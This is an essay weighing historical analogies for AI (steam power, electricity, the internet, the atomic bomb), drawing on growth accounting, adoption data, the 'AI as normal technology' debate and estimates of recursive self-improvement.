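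People usually compare AI with the atomic bomb to warn that AI is dangerous. Elon Musk wrote in August 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He later helped found OpenAI and then started a rival company, so he did not give the warning because he wanted less AI. At his company's annual meeting in May 2024, the investor Warren Buffett said that people had let a genie out of the bottle when they developed nuclear weapons, and that AI was partly out of the bottle too. Buffett had no AI company to promote, but he also said that he knew nothing about AI, so his opinion shows that the comparison had spread but is not evidence of how dangerous AI is. Christopher Nolan described an "Oppenheimer moment" in July 2023, when his film *Oppenheimer* came out, but his comparison is mostly about scientists' responsibility for what they invent.

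Others use the bomb to argue for a policy. In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI said that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2026 that selling advanced AI chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei has an interest in restricting those sales because it would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but he could still be right about the danger.

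Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Even if AI were as dangerous as the bomb, inspectors might not be able to control it. Hinton pointed out in 2023 that a country or company could work on AI in secret more easily than on nuclear weapons. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its risks, the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and earlier computing in how it spreads. But nuclear fission needs rare materials, while anyone can copy an AI model cheaply once its developers have released it, so he doubts that slow-moving treaties would be enough.

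Makrehchi also finds some reassurance in history. He argues that societies eventually absorbed every great disruption on his list, which runs from writing and the Black Death to nuclear weapons and the internet. This is weak evidence about the worst dangers, because nobody would be left to list a disruption that had ended civilisation. Makrehchi accepts that AI might still cause an unprecedented catastrophe.

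### What makes an analogy a good argument

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in scientific analogies. Horizontal relations are similarities between two cases, such as the echo of a sound and the reflection of light. Vertical relations connect the features within each case, usually as cause and effect. A list of horizontal similarities proves little. Steam engines and AI systems both consume a lot of energy and have both made some people rich, but we can't infer from these similarities what AI will do to wages.

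Paul Bartha developed this idea in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). In his view, someone who argues from analogy must state how the shared feature is connected to the result in the known case. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no important difference that would break it. An argument that meets these conditions makes its conclusion plausible enough to take seriously but does not prove it.

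Wiener's shovel illustrates this. Each row of the table gives a similarity, and the first two together are supposed to cause the third.

| Steam shovel | AI system |
|---|---|
| Does the digging that a labourer was paid to do | Does a routine task that an office worker is paid to do |
| Costs less than any wage the labourer could live on | Costs less than any wage the worker could live on |
| People can no longer earn a living by digging with a pick | People can no longer earn a living by doing that task by hand |

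This inference is sound. The cheap substitute caused the labourer's loss, and an AI system that did the same work equally well for less would be a cheap substitute too. But the conclusion applies only where AI does the whole task and customers don't mind who does it. It also leaves open whether the worker could earn a living in some other way.

Most people eventually had jobs and higher wages after steam power spread, but this doesn't show that the same will happen with AI. Both technologies replace human labour, but that isn't what created the new jobs. Steam engines couldn't keep accounts, teach children or design other engines, so people could move into that work. If AI learned to do it too, the comparison would no longer support that prediction. The prediction might still be true for another reason, for example because machines remain bad at cutting hair, but the argument would then rest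 on what AI can't do, and the history of steam would add little to it.

Wiener made the opposite mistake when he concluded that the average person would have nothing left to sell. His comparison with the steam shovel supports only the claim that routine decisions would lose value. It does not show that people have nothing to offer besides strength and routine thought, which his conclusion requires.

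Buffett's genie comparison is right that people can't uninvent AI any more than they can the bomb, because the knowledge of how to build it would survive. But the same is true of the bicycle, so the comparison shows only that AI is probably here to stay, and a claim that it is dangerous needs separate evidence.

Even a sound analogy rarely yields a numerical prediction. Wiener warned in *Cybernetics* that it was of little use to pool steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process, which had made steel cheap, because good statistics need long runs under nearly constant conditions. Anyone who uses data on steam engines to predict when AI will have its effects faces the same problem, with far fewer cases to average.

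### Is the internet a better comparison?

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist for Bloomberg, thinks people should stop comparing AI with the steam engine. In her April 2024 column in the Taipei Times, she argues that the comparison is too rosy because the harm steam did to workers is a distant memory. She adds that steam mainly changed physical work and transport, while AI also affects art, decisions and friendships, and that nobody feared a steam engine would go rogue and destroy civilisation.

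Olson also says that AI has spread within a few decades, while steam took centuries. She dates steam's spread through factories and railways to about 150 years after Watt improved the engine, which would be the 1920s, but Britain was building railways rapidly in the 1840s. Counting 150 years from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 gives a more reasonable date. For AI, Olson counts from the algorithms that shops and social media adopted over the previous two decades. Hong mentions the Perceptron, a 1958 machine modelled on networks of nerve cells, and AI's spread looks much slower if its history starts there.

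Olson prefers to compare AI with the internet, which quickly became part of daily life, changed the media and how people socialise, and raised problems of privacy, surveillance and misinformation. It also gave a few companies a great deal of power. People still feel both its benefits and its harms, so they are less likely to romanticise it.

Some of these analogies are strong by Hesse's standard. Online services threatened privacy because companies could profit from collecting personal data, and the same cause applies to companies that run chatbots, which can collect even more of it. The argument about the concentration of power hardly depends on an analogy, since Google and other companies that gained power through the internet now develop AI themselves. Makrehchi sees a similar pattern in personal computers, the internet and mobile phones, which many people used but only a few companies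 controlled.

The internet fails Olson's own test in other respects. Nobody seriously expected it to go rogue either, and it mainly carries information between people and computers, whereas an AI system can do the work itself. The steam shovel may be a better guide to what happens to an office worker when a machine takes over her tasks. Olson advises anyone who wants a single comparison to "stick with the Internet", but it would be better to choose a comparison after deciding what question to answer.

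### Do metaphors change what people want from policy?

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, collected 55 metaphors for AI in *AI Is Like…* (2023). He sorted them into five groups, according to whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is used for or what effects it will have. Comparisons with steam and the bomb mostly belong in the last group, whereas calling AI a brain describes what it is or how it works. Maas argues that metaphors can influence which problems policymakers notice and which existing laws they apply to a new technology, but his survey was not designed to measure how much any metaphor changes people's minds.

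Experiments on other topics give mixed results. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky asked people how to reduce crime in an imaginary city. Everyone read the same statistics, but some reports called crime a beast and others called it a virus. About three-quarters of those who read about a beast suggested more policing or punishment, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, added a version with no metaphor, and found no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky later found an effect again after updating the answer choices. If there is an effect, it seems to depend on details of the experiment.

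Pranav Khadpe and colleagues tested metaphors for AI in 2020. They had 260 people use a chat assistant after reading a description that suggested either high competence or low competence, for example by likening it to a toddler. A hidden person wrote the assistant's replies without knowing which description the user had read. People rated the assistant more highly if the metaphor had led them to expect less. In a separate experiment, however, people were more eager to try an assistant whose description suggested more competence. Metaphors that suggest high competence may therefore attract users but leave them less satisfied.

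That study was about a product rather than a law, and a toddler is a very different comparison from an atomic bomb. To test whether the historical comparisons affect policy, researchers could give people the same facts about AI, compare it with either the steam engine or the bomb, and ask whether they favour licences, inspections or a ban. A third group should get the facts with no comparison, because the facts alone may account for most of the effect.

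## Is AI like the steam engine?

A technology is usually called general-purpose if it is widely used, keeps improving and leads to further inventions in the industries that use it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) set out this test in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* and give the steam engine as a likely past example. In *AI as the next GPT*, Trajtenberg (2017) expects AI to become another. But a technology can pass this test without raising output soon or by much, and steam took far longer to raise output than the usual story of the Industrial Revolution suggests.

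### Steam and water power

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston into the resulting vacuum. Cooling and reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted so much heat that such engines burned about 30 pounds of coal an hour per horsepower. In 1769 James Watt patented an engine that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. His engine burned 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines reduced this to 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century and 2 pounds early in the twentieth.

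The economic historian Nicholas Crafts compared the spread of steam power in Britain with that of water power. The figures below come from his 2004 paper, *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. Costs are in the prices of the time. The first is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the others are for a textile mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap.

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) | Annual cost of one steam horsepower |
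|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (in 1910) |

Steam did not catch up with water as a source of power until 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. Water was still cheaper for many of the mill owners who kept their waterwheels, and steam power cost as much in 1830 as in 1800. Cornish tin mines, which paid a lot for coal, began using high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. Lancashire mills had cheap coal and needed very steady power, so these engines did not pay there until engineers invented a better boiler in the early 1840s. Physicists did not explain why high pressure saved fuel until around 1850.

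Ships had an even bigger problem, because the coal for a long voyage took up space that could have held cargo. In 1870 steamships could make money on trips of up to about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s they could profitably sail from Britain to the Far East.

### Do steam and AI pass the test?

Steam clearly meets the test of improvement, but it does less well on the test of use across industries. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services used hardly any. The railway is the best argument for calling steam general-purpose, because it carried goods and people for every industry.

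Railways are also the best example of an invention that steam made possible. In factories, the Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, supplied smoother power and helped manufacturers build larger plants. There is much less evidence of such effects before 1850. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power.

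AI is improving much faster than steam did. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a drop of more than 99% in two years, while steam power took 110 years to become 80% cheaper.

The evidence that AI is used throughout the economy is mixed. People in almost every kind of office job have tried it, but Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cites a global survey by the accounting firm PwC in which only 14% of workers used generative AI daily. Only 6% used AI agents, which carry out computer tasks by themselves. As for further inventions, AI has changed programming most, and programmers write software for every other industry. It has also helped mathematicians and drug researchers. AI therefore meets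 the test about as well as steam did in 1830, when most of steam's effects were still to come.

### How much did steam add to growth?

Growth accounting divides growth in output per worker into the contributions of different inputs. Suppose the owners of steam engines receive 1% of national income. If engine power per worker rises by 10%, output per worker should rise by about 0.1%, assuming that owners earn what their engines add. Economists then add a second gain from supplying steam power more efficiently, since a mill that spends less on coal leaves more for everything else. The formula is

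contribution = (income share × growth of steam capital per worker) + (output share × productivity growth in supplying steam).

Crafts applied this method to engines in mines and factories, to railways and to steamships. The table shows his figures for 1850 to 1870, with the results in percentage points of growth a year. He calculated the second gain for engines from the money saved as steam power became cheaper. By 1870, the saving compared with 1850 was 1.2% of national output, or 0.06% for each of the 20 years.

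| | Gain from more steam capital | Gain from more efficient steam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 1.2% × 5.2% = 0.06 | 1.2% ÷ 20 = 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Railways | 2.1% × 5.9% = 0.12 | 4.0% × 3.5% = 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Steamships | 0.2% × 9.7% = 0.02 | 0.7% × 1.6% = 0.01 | 0.03 |
| All steam | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The same calculation reproduces his totals for the other periods. Steam added 0.01 points a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850 and 0.31 from 1870 to 1910. Some writers quote 0.38 and 0.21 for the two periods after 1850. Those figures come from Crafts's 2003 working paper, which left out steamships.

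Steam added 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the 30 years to 1830, making the average worker only about 0.6% more productive by the end. Its contribution later peaked at 0.41 points a year, which raised productivity by about 8.5% in 20 years. By Crafts's figures, output per worker in Britain grew by a little over 1% a year in the middle of the century, so steam supplied roughly a third of the growth at its peak.

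The economist Robert Fogel would have credited steam with even less. He argued that without a new technology, investors would have put their money elsewhere and earned a normal return, so only the efficiency gain should be credited to the technology. That would halve steam's contribution from 1850 to 1870, to 0.21 points. But Crafts leaves out side effects such as larger factories and more foreign trade. He thinks these were probably greater after 1850 too, so counting them would make steam more important without making its peak any earlier.

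Information technology has added more to annual growth than steam ever did. Crafts puts its contribution in the United States at 0.68 percentage points a year from 1974 to 1990 and 1.79 points from 1996 to 2001. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which explains a little under 0.2 points of the difference. The prediction that AI will merely match steam's contribution to annual growth is therefore modest.

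### Why factories were slow to benefit from electricity

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, studied a delay with a different cause in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his power station in New York in 1882, but at the end of the century electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half in the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster. David calculated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of that acceleration.

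Early electric motors worked, but factory owners used them in buildings designed for steam. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, and the shafts had to keep turning even if only a few machines were in use. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

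The larger gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. Workers could then switch off one machine without stopping the others, and managers could arrange the machines in the order that materials passed through them. Factories no longer needed several floors around a central engine, so companies could build cheaper ones on a single level. But companies didn't want to demolish sound factories, and managers and workers had to learn new ways of organising production.

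Electricity is a closer comparison for AI than steam, at least for tasks that AI already does well. Steam spread slowly mainly because early engines used too much coal, whereas electric motors were worth using long before factories could take full advantage of them. A company can now buy access to a leading AI model in minutes, but it may keep the approval steps, job descriptions and record systems it designed for people. Where a model is still too unreliable for the job, the company is more like a mill owner in 1800 who was right to keep using water power.

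### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also make productivity statistics misleading. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and later rises above its starting point.

Suppose a company's 100 employees produce $10 million worth of goods a year, or $100,000 each. The company buys an AI system and takes ten people off their usual work to tidy its records, rewrite its procedures and train the others. Output falls to $9 million. Statisticians count the ten salaries as a cost but don't count the new procedures as an investment, so productivity seems to have fallen to $90,000 per person. Three years later, everyone is back at their usual work and output is $12 million. Productivity now seems to be $120,000 per person, but part of the increase is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

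Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that counting such investment in computers and software would have raised the level of US productivity in 2017 by 15.9%. Kristina McElheran and colleagues also found some direct evidence of a dip. In Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, adopting AI reduced productivity at first. Companies that had adopted AI before 2017 and stayed in business grew faster later on, though leaving out the companies that didn't survive makes this result look better. The study covered industrial uses of AI from before ChatGPT.

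The J-curve can also be used to excuse a useless technology, which would reduce productivity at first too because employees would waste time on it. Low productivity alone therefore can't show that a boom is coming. Researchers need separate evidence that companies are investing in new procedures and that early adopters eventually do better.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument that AI will follow this pattern is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy over decades and think people can remain in control of it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

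*AI as Normal Technology* divides technological change into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Narayanan gives an example from software in slides for the World Bank. Researchers invent the language model. A company turns it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals adopt the product and make simple apps with it. Over time, everyone may expect software tailored to their own needs, which would require companies to work differently.

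New inventions depend on hardware and on researchers' willingness to try unfashionable ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades. Turning an invention into a product can take even longer when mistakes are costly. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but this took more than two decades because developers could not let cars that drove badly practice freely on public roads. Hospitals had a similar problem with a program from the software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program, which had learned to use a doctor's earlier prescription of antibiotics as one of its clues, did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

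Adoption takes time because people have to change their habits. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Adoption can take even longer if it requires a change in the law or cooperation between organisations. They give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

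Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is strongest for high-stakes decisions by institutions. They had examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. But a doctor can open a chatbot on her own phone, without the approval that a court or insurer must give before such software is used. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors were using AI in some way. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many used it for tasks such as typing up notes, and that the share who asked it for help with diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

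### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disagrees about how fast AI is spreading, but his main objection concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. If this worked, the early models that companies are slowly learning to use would soon be obsolete. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that a better model can't remove external obstacles, such as regulations and the time people need to learn. Their answer seems right about a law that requires human approval, but it is less convincing about reliability, because a model that made far fewer mistakes would give companies and regulators less reason for caution.

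Others question the word "normal". In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes how the essay measures adoption and argues that a change can be gradual and still be unlike any earlier one. Steam, for example, took most of a century to become important and still had no real precedent. So nobody can tell from how quickly AI spreads whether its final effects will be familiar.

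In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also weaken their position by describing their central claim, that AI affects society only when people put it to use, as "very weak" and "almost tautological". Few people would deny that claim, but it doesn't imply that AI will take decades to change society. That prediction depends on how long people take to put AI to use, which Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the histories of electricity, computers and the internet.

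In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan told a conference of AI researchers in July 2026 that the framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. He added that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The original essay said its argument would hold however much AI research sped up, but the 2025 guide admitted in a footnote that self-improvement would make the authors more likely to be wrong.

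### How widely do people use AI?

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, which people often cite as proof that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor object that having access to a product differs from using it heavily, and that ChatGPT had only 200 million users a year later. Growth then sped up, and OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026. Steam power in Britain took 40 years, from 1830 to 1870, to grow by a slightly larger factor.

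The number of users is still a poor measure of AI's effect on output. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to paid work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Someone who asks for a recipe or help with a difficult letter may benefit a lot, but the benefit hardly shows up in national output. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which amounts to assuming that people get a quarter more done while using it.

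Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The US Census Bureau regularly asks companies whether they use it, and the share saying yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that rate, half of American firms would use AI in about five more years. When an earlier version of the question asked only about producing goods and services, 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 9% in mid-2025. But a company can answer yes if one employee uses AI to write advertisements, so these figures don't show whether any company has reorganised its work.

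The historian Lee Vinsel told fellow historians in November 2026 that people are taking up generative AI in the most ordinary way imaginable (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). The level of business use does look ordinary, but the speed is harder to call ordinary, because ChatGPT had been available for only four years. National productivity figures could not have shown the effects of steam in 1773, four years after Watt's patent, or of electricity in 1886, four years after Edison's power station opened.

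### More code, but not much more software

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

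By the largest figure, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding and produced 1.3 times as many releases, so each release involved about twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the software, but better software would probably have been downloaded more. More likely, releases rose less than coding because writing code is only one step. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it. Similarly, a cotton mill that doubled its spinning without hiring more weavers would not have produced much more cloth.

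This fits David's account of factories that attached electric motors to old shafts. The gap should narrow if software companies change how they test and approve code, so the study will be worth repeating. If the gap stays the same after companies reorganise, the limit may be how much new software people need. Narayanan and Kapoor have since applied their framework to software engineering. Their *At a glance* lists a June 2026 essay on why AI has not replaced software engineers and why they predict it won't.

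### Has AI raised national productivity?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. He took this as a sign that the country was starting to benefit from its earlier investment in AI. As one of the economists who proposed the J-curve, he had expected such a rise.

Judging by the usage figures, AI probably can't explain all of the increase. If AI makes people 25% more productive while they use it, its share of working hours would have to rise by about 5 percentage points in a year to add 1.3 points to that year's growth. The highest estimate of its total share in August 2024 was 3.5%. AI could have contributed part of the increase, but productivity also varies from year to year for many other reasons. During the computer boom, American output per worker grew by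 2.43% a year for six years, which is much stronger evidence than one good year.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made a much lower forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the productivity of labour and capital together, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He started from an estimate that AI can affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their importance in the economy. Businesses would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which is 4.6% of all tasks. AI would reduce the cost of these tasks by about 14.4%, and

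4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%.

Spread over ten years, this is about 0.07 points a year, which is more than Crafts estimates for steam before 1830 and about a third of his estimate for 1830 to 1850. But his estimates also include the effect of giving workers more machinery.

Acemoglu's method makes it easy to see how his forecast could be wrong. He took the cost savings from early experiments, such as one on writing with ChatGPT, and the 23% from a study of computer vision rather than language models. AI can do much more now. Doubling all three of his inputs would make the result eight times as large, or about 5.3% over the decade, which is slightly more per year than steam added at its peak. The forecast runs to 2034, but it could be proved wrong sooner. If AI caused half of the increase in productivity growth that Brynjolfsson reported, it added about 0.65 points in 2025 alone, almost as much as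 Acemoglu expected in ten years.

### What happened to wages?

Many people who compare AI with the Industrial Revolution worry that workers will lose out for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, real wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

Steam can't have caused much of this early gap, because it contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830. Water-powered machines, rapid population growth and expensive food during the wars with France are more likely causes. Wages caught up during the decades when steam was spreading fastest. Crafts (2021) concludes in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the first Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for a general-purpose technology greatly harming workers' living standards.

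An average can hide people who lost everything, such as handloom weavers. Trajtenberg argues that the losers from a new technology tend to be middle-aged people with less education, who rarely recover. Voters today, he adds, are less willing to put up with this than people were in the early nineteenth century. He also warns that AI might do most of the new jobs it creates. He therefore wants governments to favor inventions that extend what people can do over ones that replace them.

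### A new method of invention

Crafts also compares AI with the Industrial Revolution in a very different way. He thinks the revolution mattered most for "the invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run, rather than for any quick gain in productivity. His earlier figures fit this description. Greater efficiency added nothing to British growth in 1760–80, 0.3 percentage points a year over the next 50 years, and 0.75 points a year in the middle of the nineteenth century. No single machine caused this increase. Since AI may make research more productive, Crafts thinks it could be the basis of another industrial revolution.

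If he is right, comparing AI with the steam engine understates what it could do, and adding up the hours that office workers save would miss its main effect. The proper test would be whether scientists and engineers make useful discoveries faster. Business Standard reports that AI has begun to solve problems that had puzzled leading mathematicians for years, which gives his view some support. Two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026 are less encouraging. AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished machine-learning research projects, but the scientists who originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

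Researchers in other fields face a further obstacle because they can't test a new drug or economic policy on a computer alone. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that learning whether these work often requires experiments on people, and that societies won't and shouldn't let such experiments increase as fast as computing power. An AI system might propose a thousand promising drugs in a day, but doctors would still need years to find out which are safe.

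## Is AI like the atomic bomb?

The steam engine took most of a century after Watt's patent to make much difference to British output. The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima three weeks later. Someone who compares AI with the bomb may mean that AI's power will jump just as suddenly, that AI will improve itself in a kind of chain reaction, that it endangers everyone, or that states will race to build it. Any of these claims can be true without the others.

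### A jump in power

The Grand Slam, the heaviest bomb that any air force had dropped in war before August 1945, weighed about 10 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 6.5 tonnes of TNT. Fat Man, the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki, weighed 4.67 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 21,000 tonnes. The explosive yield per tonne of weapon was therefore

Grand Slam: 6.5 ÷ 10 = 0.65 tonnes of TNT

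Fat Man: 21,000 ÷ 4.67 = about 4,500 tonnes of TNT,

an increase of about 6,900 times. The Grand Slam's heavy steel case accounts for only a little of this. According to AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, nobody in 1940 had ever made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT. By 1960 the best nuclear weapons were 5 million times as powerful.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures the jump in explosive power in years of earlier progress. Gunpowder, which dates from around 800, has about half the power of TNT, and the best chemical explosive before Fat Man had a little under twice the power of TNT. Explosive power therefore doubled roughly once every 600 years. Fat Man added another 11 doublings at once, which would have taken about 7,000 years at the old rate. Under other assumptions about the trend, the jump still equals more than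 3,000 years of progress.

New technologies often work poorly at first, which makes their arrival less abrupt. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* explains why the atomic bomb had to be powerful from the start. Splitting atomic nuclei releases vastly more energy than any chemical reaction, and a bomb with much less uranium or plutonium would lose too many neutrons to explode properly.

The jump was much smaller by other measures. AI Impacts estimates that a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, in 2014 prices. It puts the same explosive power from an atomic bomb like Fat Man at $16,800, counting only the cost of building one more bomb, or $111,000 including a share of the cost of the whole project. These estimates are rough, and the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. The atomic bomb also didn't greatly increase the number of people an air force could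 kill in one raid. In March 1945 about 280 American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiaries, while a single atomic bomb killed a similar number in Hiroshima.

AI has no measure as simple as tonnes of TNT, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of its inputs. The amount of computation used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have also cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. Together, these give growth of about 13-fold a year in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute takes about three years to grow by as large a factor as explosive power did between the best chemical explosive and Fat Man.

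AI's inputs are growing very fast, but they have been for years. Its abilities also seem to follow a trend. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each tenfold increase in training computation has added about 15 points to the score. This has held fairly well over a very wide range of computation, though public data on computation are poor for models since 2024.

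Results on a single test can jump suddenly, which looks much more like the bomb. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to at least 62.7% by September. Steady improvement can produce such a leap if a task has many steps and one mistake ruins the result. Suppose a model has to get ten steps right in a row. If its reliability on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11% (0.8¹⁰) to 60% (0.95¹⁰). The leap therefore isn't evidence of a discovery like nuclear energy, though it still matters to anyone whose job or computer security depended on the model failing.

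### The chain reaction

AI Impacts also warns against confusing the jump in explosive power with the chain reaction, in which a pile of uranium suddenly goes from almost inert to violently active.

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape from the uranium, and others hit atoms without splitting them. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of these neutrons that split another nucleus. If 1,000 nuclei split at the start, the number that split *n* generations later is 1,000 × *k*ⁿ.

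| Generation | *k* = 0.9 | *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 900 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 349 | 2,594 |
| 20 | 122 | 6,727 |
| 50 | 5 | 117,391 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 13.8 million |

With *k* at 0.9, 1,000 initial splits lead to about 10,000 in total before the reaction dies out, since 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10,000. With *k* at 1.1, the reaction grows until the uranium runs out or blows itself apart. Adding uranium raises *k* because fewer neutrons escape. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago spent about two weeks building a pile of uranium and graphite, and every reaction in it died out. Then the last layer raised *k* to about 1.0006, and once the team pulled out the control rods, the pile's power doubled about every two minutes.

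The British mathematician I. J. Good applied a similar idea to AI in 1965. He argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Suppose researchers use a new AI model to gain 10 points on some measure of ability, and each gain makes possible another that is 0.9 times as large. The gains are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, and their total never exceeds 100. If each gain is 1.1 times the one before, the total grows without limit. But after three rounds the totals are about 27 and 33, which would be hard to tell apart with the measures we have, so someone watching the early rounds might not know which process they were in.

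The comparison with uranium is loose. A neutron chain reaction stops when *k* is below 1, but AI would keep its earlier improvements, and companies could still add researchers and computers. A generation of neutrons in a bomb lasts about a hundred-millionth of a second, while a new generation of AI models takes months to develop. Physicists could measure *k* and knew that it depended on the amount, purity and arrangement of the material. AI's equivalent depends on how research is organised and which problems remain, and either could change within a year.

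### Is AI's feedback strong enough?

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues tried to estimate AI's equivalent of *k* in September 2026. They asked whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They point out that automating AI research alone might not cause the explosion that Good assumed it would, because new ideas may get harder to find or something other than research labour may hold progress back.

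Their calculation follows a 1% improvement in algorithms around the loop. Such an improvement raises the capabilities index by about 0.065 points. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. To complete the loop at full strength, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by 1%, which means that a whole point has to raise it by

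1% ÷ 0.065 = about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% a point. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compared this with a 16-point rise on the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At 15% a point, the engineers would have become about nine times as productive.

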